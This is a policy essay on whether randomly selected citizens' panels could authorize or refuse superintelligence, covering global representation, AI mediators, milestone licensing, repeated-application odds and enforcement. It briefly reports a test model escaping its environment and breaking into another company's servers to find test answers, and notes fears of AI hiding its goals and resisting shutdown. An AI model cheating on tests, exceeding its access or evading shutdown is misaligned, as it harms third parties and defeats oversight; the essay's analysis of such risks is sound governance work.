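A similar statement before a referendum on superintelligence could explain why the panel believed some experts and not others, and what worried the members who disagreed. The statement's influence would also make a poor briefing more harmful, because a misleading claim that the 100 panel members failed to notice would reach every voter with the panel's endorsement.

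### People in other countries

A pamphlet only helps people who have a vote. If an American company built an uncontrollable superintelligence, a Dane would be in as much danger as an American, but Danes elect nobody in Congress and could not serve on an American panel. Congress might give the panel authority over Americans, but it could not give the panel authority over Danes because it has none itself. The same would be true of a Chinese panel, or of a referendum with 100% support in the country that held it.

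Governments already expose foreigners to danger without asking them, for instance by burning coal or building nuclear reactors near a border. The ability to impose such risks does not mean that people across the border have agreed to them. Foreigners' lack of consent is less of a problem when a country refuses to authorize superintelligence, because the refusal may delay benefits they wanted but leaves them free to pursue those benefits elsewhere.

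Giving every country a veto would respect national consent but make approval almost impossible, because one hostile or badly run panel could stop everyone. If each of the United Nations' 193 member states held a panel with a 95% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all would approve would be 0.95¹⁹³, or about 0.005%.

A single lottery for the whole world would avoid the veto problem. Using rounded figures for 2026 and a world population of 8.3 billion, the average number of seats for four countries would be:

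| Country | Population | Seats out of 100 | Seats out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.47 billion | 17.7 | 177 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0 | 170 |
| United States | 350 million | 4.2 | 42 |
| Denmark | 6 million | 0.07 | 0.7 |

Denmark would have a 93% chance of getting no seat in an assembly of 100 and a 49% chance in an assembly of 1,000. At least 93 of the UN's member states would have nobody in the smaller assembly. Selecting members this way is fair to individuals, since each Dane has the same chance as each Indian, but people in small countries might find it hard to see the members as "like them".

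The United States would have about four of the 100 seats, although it is home to several of the leading developers. An American government that thought superintelligence vital to its security would be unlikely to obey an assembly that was 96% foreign. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 members could block approval, and India and China would have about 35 between them. These members wouldn't necessarily vote together, but those from countries that punish dissent might be afraid to oppose their government's policy. A secret ballot would help them vote freely, but they might still be afraid to speak openly in discussions.

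### Many national panels or one global panel

The Danish Board of Technology tried a third arrangement in World Wide Views, which began in 2009 with climate change. Panels in many countries met on the same day, used the same briefing and voted on the same questions. Members could take part in their own country and language, and organisers could compare the countries' answers directly. But members never had to answer arguments from other countries' panels, and any mistake in the shared briefing affected every panel.

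The results of national panels are also hard to combine. If every country's panel had 100 members, each Danish member would stand for 60,000 people and each Indian member for 14.7 million, about 245 times as many. Weighting the panels by population would correct this, but the Danish panel would then have almost no effect on the total. A treaty could require two majorities, one of the world's population and one of countries, so that neither a few large countries nor many small ones could approve superintelligence alone.

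The Global Assembly of 2021 brought people from around the world into one online discussion of climate change. Members had to pause while translators repeated what they had said. The organisers couldn't translate all the learning materials, and the quality of translation varied. English speakers had easier access to information because English was the common language. The framing may also have favoured richer people, since it emphasised cutting emissions over adapting to a warmer climate. A global assembly on superintelligence could have a similar bias if it concentrated on jobs in rich countries.

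The assembly has a permanent successor, launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others (Patel and Wilson 2025, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). It was to begin with climate and take up AI in early 2026. Patel directs the new assembly and Wilson runs a foundation that helped to plan it, so both have reason to be optimistic. The plan for its work on AI begins with "institutional docking", or connecting the assembly to bodies that can act on its conclusions.

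A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global deliberation. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and made recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work could bring in people whom governments rarely consult, but much more would be needed to create a body that could authorize superintelligence.

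No world parliament exists to delegate power to a global assembly. States could instead agree by treaty that none of them would license superintelligence without the assembly's approval, and its authority would then come from the states. Even this would be imperfect consent, because many governments that signed would not have been freely elected. It would still be better than letting one country decide for the rest.

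### Using AI to include more people

Software could let more people deliberate together. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions, and an AI model drafts statements for the group, then revises them in response to the participants' criticisms. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often preferred these statements to those of human mediators. The method is useful for finding common ground, but people may like a statement because it is vague enough for both sides to sign.

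Participants still have to do the writing and criticising themselves. Anthis and colleagues therefore tested "pluralistic agents", AI representatives that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. Their 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent took the participant's place. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy.

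On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the direct discussion 7.6 on average, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. The researchers emphasise results from longer questionnaires, on which the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. On the 10-point scale, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

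The comparison also favors the agents, because even the "direct" discussion included no other people. When the researchers asked how agents would compare with a discussion among people, participants were evenly split. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

That complaint fits the results of 5,947 discussions the researchers ran with simulated people. These agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. A company or campaign group could teach its supporters these tactics, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

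The agents also agreed too quickly. In 1,000 earlier trials, agents for simulated people wrote policies on AI swarms (large groups of AI agents working together), and every group agreed at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets to force some disagreement, since money for one priority had to come from another. On superintelligence, agents this agreeable might settle on "proceed once it is safe" and leave the people they represented as divided as before.

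An agent could read confidential safety tests that a company or government couldn't show to the public. Anthis and colleagues see this kind of access as an advantage, but here it would be a drawback. The person the agent represented would be agreeing to a risk based on evidence she had never seen, through a representative whose reasoning she couldn't fully check. She would also miss the chance to change her mind during the discussion.

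### Simulated citizens

A government could save even more time by asking an AI model to imitate people instead of involving them. Landemore has considered using AI to predict what everyone would decide after deliberating. Anthis and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to take the idea seriously, in which AI representatives predicted people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did.

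Predicting the answers of a whole population is harder. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In those tests, simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal when they were not.

Both errors would be serious in a decision about superintelligence. The first could make a disagreement that exists within every age group look like a conflict between young and old. The second could erase small minorities, such as the 5% of Americans who support unregulated development. It could also make a bare majority for approval look like overwhelming public support.

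Pew compared the simulations with real survey answers. Researchers can't do the same for how the world's population would judge superintelligence after months of discussion, because that discussion has never happened. They could compare simulated panels with real ones on smaller questions, such as parking policy, but success there would be weak evidence about a choice nobody has faced before. Simulations might still help organisers rehearse an assembly. For example, organisers could use them to look for questions that people might misunderstand, then test the wording on real people.

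### Whether AI can fairly mediate a decision about AI

Whoever writes a group's draft has some power over its conclusion, as the lawyers did at the French climate convention. An AI mediator would have the same power in every group at once. If the company that wanted permission had built the mediator, even a small bias in its favour could affect millions of conversations, and the people in any one of them probably wouldn't notice.

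Choosing a different company's model would not fully solve this. In the simulated discussions, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the other four models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Anthis and colleagues also cite evidence that agents with opposing political positions drift towards the model's leanings as they debate. The leading developers might all lean in favour of AI. The eight authors are affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini wrote the groups' drafts, although many of their findings are unfavourable to the method.

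AI mediators also create a circularity that human mediators don't. One of the main fears about superintelligence is that AI systems may pursue goals their developers didn't intend and hide the fact. A panel that relied on AI to summarise the evidence for that fear would have to assume that the AI was trustworthy, which is part of what the panel had met to judge.

The objection is weaker for tasks that people can check. AI translation would have helped the Global Assembly a great deal, and bilingual members or human translators could correct a sample of it. They would need to check languages with little training data most closely, because AI translates those less well. Timekeeping and transcription are also fairly safe. Summarising arguments, drafting the verdict and speaking for absent people are much harder to check, because a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

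If a panel used AI for drafting, human mediators could write a rival draft, and members could choose between them without knowing which was which. Members would then debate the wording and vote on it themselves. This would catch some bias, though not if members preferred the AI's draft because it was more persuasive.

Even a strictly neutral AI system might reduce public acceptance of the panel. In the experiment with 746 people, those who used AI more and had a higher opinion of it were more satisfied with all three processes. People who distrust AI are therefore the least likely to be satisfied by an AI-run decision, and many of them would also be on the losing side if that decision approved superintelligence.

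## Standing assemblies that would renew or refuse permission as AI advances

Most citizens' assemblies answer one question and disband. This suits a decision about marriage law better than one about AI, because an answer about AI can go out of date within a year or two. Meta's first forum discussed chatbots, and its second, a year later, discussed AI agents. Several writers have proposed bodies that could return to the subject as the technology advances, but their proposals differ greatly in how much power members would have.

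### Proposals for assemblies on advanced AI

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. The assembly would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They published the idea in September 2026, less than two weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace.

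They use a game called the stag hunt to explain why the race continued anyway. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag to a hare, so he leaves only if he doubts the others will stay.

To apply this to two countries, suppose for illustration that a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it should slow down if p is above 75%. Nobody has to force it to, but it needs good evidence that its rival will slow down too. Landemore and Tang think this takes both verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies to judge them against the companies' own limits wouldn't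 convince a rival government.

The argument fails if a country whose rival slows down gains more by racing than by slowing down too. If racing in that case were worth 5, it would be the better choice at every value of p, and no witness could change that. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang think is the wrong model. President Trump seems to disagree with them. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes his view that "whoever wins AI, wins".

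In August, Landemore had proposed a quicker plan, because she doubted there was time to organise a full global assembly first. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and people would discuss the draft with each other online. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would then report to a global assembly convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

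No court could enforce this constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners cite and many governments violate. She expects countries and companies that refuse to join to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. She accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that AI models have their own biases, and relies on the later stages to correct both. But if superintelligence arrived before those stages, the only public verdict would come from a consultation run on the developers' own platforms.

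Under an older version of the idea, published in Fortune (2023), the United Nations would commission the assembly and other groups, including leaders in AI, would design it. An assembly could also gain power through a company's board. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested supplementing or replacing OpenAI's appointed board with a worldwide citizens' assembly. Such an assembly might be able to stop OpenAI, but not its competitors.

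In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and the public. The proposal relies on the government's spending power, because a company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. If AI capabilities changed enough to make a constitution inadequate, the government's AI testing centre could recall the council to amend it.

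That recall power is the most useful part of the plan for superintelligence. But the council has to choose three constitutions, so it can influence how a company's models behave but can't refuse to allow the models. A company could also give up its federal contracts. Most would probably rather keep them, but one that expected to build superintelligence soon might consider them a small loss.

Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and global questions, with a "meta-jury" to settle conflicts between them and a public ledger of every hearing, vote and expert briefing. Each jury could study its subject in more depth, but if the economic jury favoured superintelligence and the safety jury opposed it, the meta-jury would make the decision. The ledger would also need to leave out how each member voted, or companies would know whom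 to reward.

A British petition requested the strongest promise so far, that the government "must enact" the recommendations of a national assembly on AI. The petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. So few signatures are only weak evidence about public opinion, since many people may never have seen the petition. The promise would be hard to keep because a government can't know whether it is able to carry out recommendations that nobody has written yet, as Macron discovered with the climate convention.

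### What to leave to experts

The August 2026 essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies should set values in advance and review conduct afterwards. Members can judge how much risk a society should bear and whether an institution later kept within its limits. They are badly placed to work out why an AI system has malfunctioned, because that takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set.

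This division is sensible for most AI policy, but decisions about permitting superintelligence are harder to divide this way. Experts can report that a system passed 990 of 1,000 safety tests. Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk people will accept, but also on whether the ten failures were minor, which is a technical judgement. An assembly could reduce this problem by deciding before the tests which kinds of failure would rule out approval. Its other task, reviewing conduct afterwards, would be of little use if a system nobody could control had already been released.

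### An illustration of a milestone system

A capability milestone is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which continuing requires a new decision. The system below and its numbers are only examples.

A law would set three milestones and forbid anyone to develop a system beyond the next one without permission. The first might be AI that can do most AI research without human help, the second AI that outperforms experts in most fields, and the third superintelligence. Technical agencies would write the tests for each level, and an assembly would decide whether the milestones were far enough apart. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that could supply the technical part by giving government agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

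Testers assigned by the government would then certify how close each system was to the next milestone. They would measure its total ability, because a developer could otherwise divide a large advance into many small ones. They would also need access during training and a warning level below the milestone, since a system could pass the milestone between two tests. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, but lawmakers are still learning what auditors do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Money is another problem. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's work on drugs.

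Once a system reached the warning level, its developer could apply to move to the next stage. A small standing council, with rotating members like East Belgium's, would draw two panels of 100 people from a pool of volunteers recruited in advance. The council would organise the panels but have no vote. The panels would meet separately, with different witnesses and facilitators. Permission would require a majority in each panel. Otherwise, a second vote, combined across both panels, would decide between "no" and "not yet".

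| Result | What the developer may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with conditions | Continue as far as the next milestone | 12 months, or until a condition fails |
| Not yet | Stay below the milestone | Until testers confirm that the missing evidence exists, and for at least a year |
| No | Stay below the milestone | Two years |
| No verdict | Stay below the milestone | Until the panels give a verdict |

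If members answered "not yet", they would have to name the evidence they wanted, so that the developer knew what to supply and a later panel could tell whether it had done so. When permission expired, new panels would decide whether to renew it. If they refused, the developer would have to shut down or restrict whatever it had built under the old permission.

The last row matters as much as the others because, if silence counted as permission, a government could approve superintelligence by failing to pay for the panels. Kornbluh recommends default rules that take effect when an agency misses a deadline, and points out that Congress wrote such rules into a 1984 law on hazardous waste. If the environmental regulator didn't set treatment standards in time, companies could no longer dump the waste on land. A ban that continues by default would similarly give developers a reason to want the panels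 to meet.

It would also give opponents a reason to delay them. The law could let an applicant ask a court to order a meeting if the council hadn't called one within 60 days. The court could enforce the deadline but couldn't grant the permission itself.

### Whether panels can keep up

Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. In a comment on it, he expected new models that significantly raised the risks "every couple of weeks". At that rate, about 23 would come out during a citizens' assembly of average length, 47 weeks. Kornbluh also reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. If other developers' models did the same, AI would advance as much during a 47-week assembly as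 it previously did in nearly two years.

Vergne thinks lottery-based panels can keep up with AI because they can reconvene quickly. His main example, the French climate convention, doesn't support this, because its seven weekends of meetings were spread over more than eight months.

A panel in the milestone system could be faster, since the volunteers, the basic briefing and the wording of the question would be ready before anyone applied. Drawing members by lot and preparing them might take two weeks, five weekend meetings held two weeks apart would take eight more, and the vote and report another two. The total of 12 weeks is about as long as South Korea's government allowed for its panel on two reactors. AI could save some time on administration. Tang describes a Taiwanese assembly that met online in 45 rooms of ten people, where small language models combined the rooms' ideas, a job that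 usually takes human facilitators a week. Members would still have to do their own thinking, and any AI summary of their arguments would need checking.

Even if the panels took only 12 weeks, six new models could appear before the vote. The panels would therefore have to approve tests and limits that applied to any system, rather than judge one model. Developers would also have to stay below the milestone while the panels met, so that no new model made their decision obsolete.

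Most AI products would never need a panel. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang considers translation safe and says it should keep accelerating, while developers should redirect computing power away from systems that nobody understands. The comparison is helpful, but much of the difficulty lies in general-purpose models, because the same model can translate a letter and help with dangerous research.

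Pausing for 12 weeks at each of three milestones would still add 36 weeks if every panel said yes the first time, and much more if any refused. A country that paused for 12 weeks while a rival kept working at the doubled pace could fall behind by as much progress as used to take 24 weeks. Governments would accept the pauses much more readily if their rivals stopped at the same milestones.

### Asking until the answer is yes

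A refusal in this system only postpones the decision. Suppose 45% of the public would favour permission after deliberating. By the earlier calculation, a randomly drawn panel of 100 that decided by simple majority would wrongly approve 13% of the time, or 13.46% before rounding. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − (1 − 0.1346)ᵏ,

which is about 51% for five tries. Requiring two panels to agree reduces the chance for each try to 0.1346², or about 2%.

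| Rule for approval | Chance of a yes when 45% of the public would approve | Chance of at least one yes in five tries at 45% | Chance of a yes when 55% of the public would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of one panel | 13% | 51% | 82% |
| Majority of each of two panels | 2% | 9% | 67% |
| 58 votes out of 100 on one panel | 0.6% | 3% | 31% |

A 58-vote threshold protects better against an unlucky draw than a second panel does. But it would usually block a system that only a narrow majority of the public would accept, though 55% support is hardly "strong public buy-in". A second panel can catch problems that a threshold can't, such as a facilitator who steers the first panel's discussion or a witness who misleads its members.

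Real panels would tend to agree with each other. If they always did, a second panel would add no protection and the chance would stay at 13%, but the developer would also gain nothing by applying repeatedly. The true figures are probably somewhere in between.

A refusal should cover everyone who wants to pass that milestone. If each company could apply separately, five companies could make five attempts in one year. With a shared two-year wait after each refusal, the fifth attempt would come at least eight years after the first.

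A later panel may approve what an earlier one refused for good reason, because safety research has made progress or the public has changed its mind. The size of the change helps distinguish this from chance. With panels of 100, chance could easily explain a rise in support from 48 votes to 52, but a rise from 30 to 65 would be very unlikely unless something had changed. The law could require another panel whenever support rose by less than 14 points between a refusal and an approval, since chance can produce a difference of roughly that size.

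### The last point at which a refusal works

Renewing permission every 12 months makes sense only while someone can still withdraw it, and nobody could do so once a superintelligence had escaped human control. Permission could become irrevocable even if the system obeyed its owners. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that people would keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controlled it let them. Their right to hold a citizens' panel would presumably depend on the controllers too.

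The last chance to refuse permission must therefore come before anyone builds such a system, because a check before release would be too late. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes how a model that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment and broke into another AI company's servers to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI admitted in its report that cheating had happened before, but the earlier cheating became public only after an outside company had been harmed. If a superintelligence did the same, a law that applied only to released products would not cover it.

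Kornbluh describes a bill that would require testers to check models before release or broad internal use. This would catch more, but a developer could still train a system and try it on a small scale before the check. For superintelligence, permission would have to come before the training run. Other American legislators would require large developers to keep a working off switch. That is a good condition for weaker systems, but successfully shutting one down doesn't prove that a much more capable system would allow it.

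The first milestone may be the last one at which a panel can be relied on to have time to decide. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a real risk that automating AI research will speed up development until people can't understand or control the results. An AI system that could improve itself might then pass the second and third milestones in less than the 12 weeks a panel needs. Members deciding whether to allow automated AI research would need to know that they might in effect be deciding on superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning such self-improvement, which would keep the later milestones useful as decision points for as long as the ban held.

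The best evidence about whether a system is safe comes from testing the system itself, but once that system exists, it may be too late to refuse permission. A panel that meets early enough to stop superintelligence has to rely on tests of weaker systems and on experts' predictions about a stronger one. If it requires direct proof of safety before giving permission, it may have to keep refusing, because nobody can provide that proof without building the system first.

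### Capture and growing expertise

A company trying to influence Frazier's council would know who its 100 members were and have up to two years to win over 51 of them. It could do so legally, with invitations, flattery and the prospect of a job. Campaigners who wanted to stop AI could try the same, though they usually have less money. The council would also start with a three-month briefing compiled by experts from government and industry, and would choose among constitutions partly written by AI companies. Members might absorb the companies' way of thinking even if no one tried to corrupt them.

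Long service also has advantages. Experienced members would recognise an evasive answer and remember what a company had promised the year before. They would also depend less on officials to explain things, a dependence that worried Landa and Pevnick about short terms.

Members who become experts also stop resembling the public. The Belgian panel's members came to trust AI much more in only three weekends, and two years of meetings could change members' views further. This might improve their judgement, but the council would then be closer to a small regulator than to a sample of the population, and its approval would be weaker evidence that the public agreed.

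The illustrative system deals with this by keeping experienced members out of the vote. Developers would not know who the voting members were until the draw, and those members would leave after 12 weeks. Former members could apply their experience on the standing council. The 2023 article in Fortune similarly recommended that people who had served on earlier assemblies help govern the global one.

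Lobbyists would then target the council, since it would control the briefing and the list of witnesses. To make this harder, a third of the council could leave every six months, and former members could face a five-year ban on working for AI companies. Supporters and opponents of the application could each choose one witness the council couldn't reject. The council would also need funding that didn't depend on the annual budget, or a government could cut it off, as the Danish parliament did with the Board of Technology. Kornbluh recommends independent funding for an AI regulator for much the same reason.

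### Companies and states that ignore a refusal

A national law could let regulators revoke the licences of a company that built superintelligence after a refusal, and let courts fine it, close its data centres and imprison its managers. Kornbluh would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue, which would help if the national government didn't want to enforce its own rules. But punishing a company afterwards wouldn't help if its mistake couldn't be undone, so regulators would have to detect a forbidden training run early enough to stop it.

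Critics think the monitoring needed to enforce a refusal would be intolerable. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that after the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". How far he is right depends mostly on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. If it needs one of the world's largest data centres, inspectors could monitor only those. If better methods let a small company build superintelligence on its own computers, enforcement would mean watching a great many people. Panels should hear what enforcement would involve before they vote, because some members who oppose superintelligence may also oppose the monitoring needed to prevent it.

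In the United States, a company that obeyed a global assembly's refusal might be punished for it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a warning from President Trump that any AI company trying to slow development would face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The companies later signed a voluntary accord with the White House and began setting up their own standards body. They modelled it on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, but unlike that organisation, it doesn't answer to a government regulator.

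Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the administration rejected a slowdown. An assembly's refusal would be more carefully considered than poll answers and harder to dismiss as a reaction to the news, but the same government could still dismiss it if only the assembly's reputation backed it.

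The penalties Landemore expects, such as exclusion from deals on chips, would work best against countries that depend on others for computing power. They would affect the United States much less, because its companies design many of the most advanced chips. A treaty could promise stronger sanctions, but a country close to superintelligence might decide that it could finish building it before the sanctions began to hurt.

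Secret projects would be even harder to stop, particularly if a government ran them. Inspectors could look for unusual electricity use and missing chips. A secret project's own researchers would be the most likely to know about it, and the long list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that some might object. A treaty could require its members to protect any researcher who reported a forbidden training run, and to offer asylum to those whose own government was responsible.
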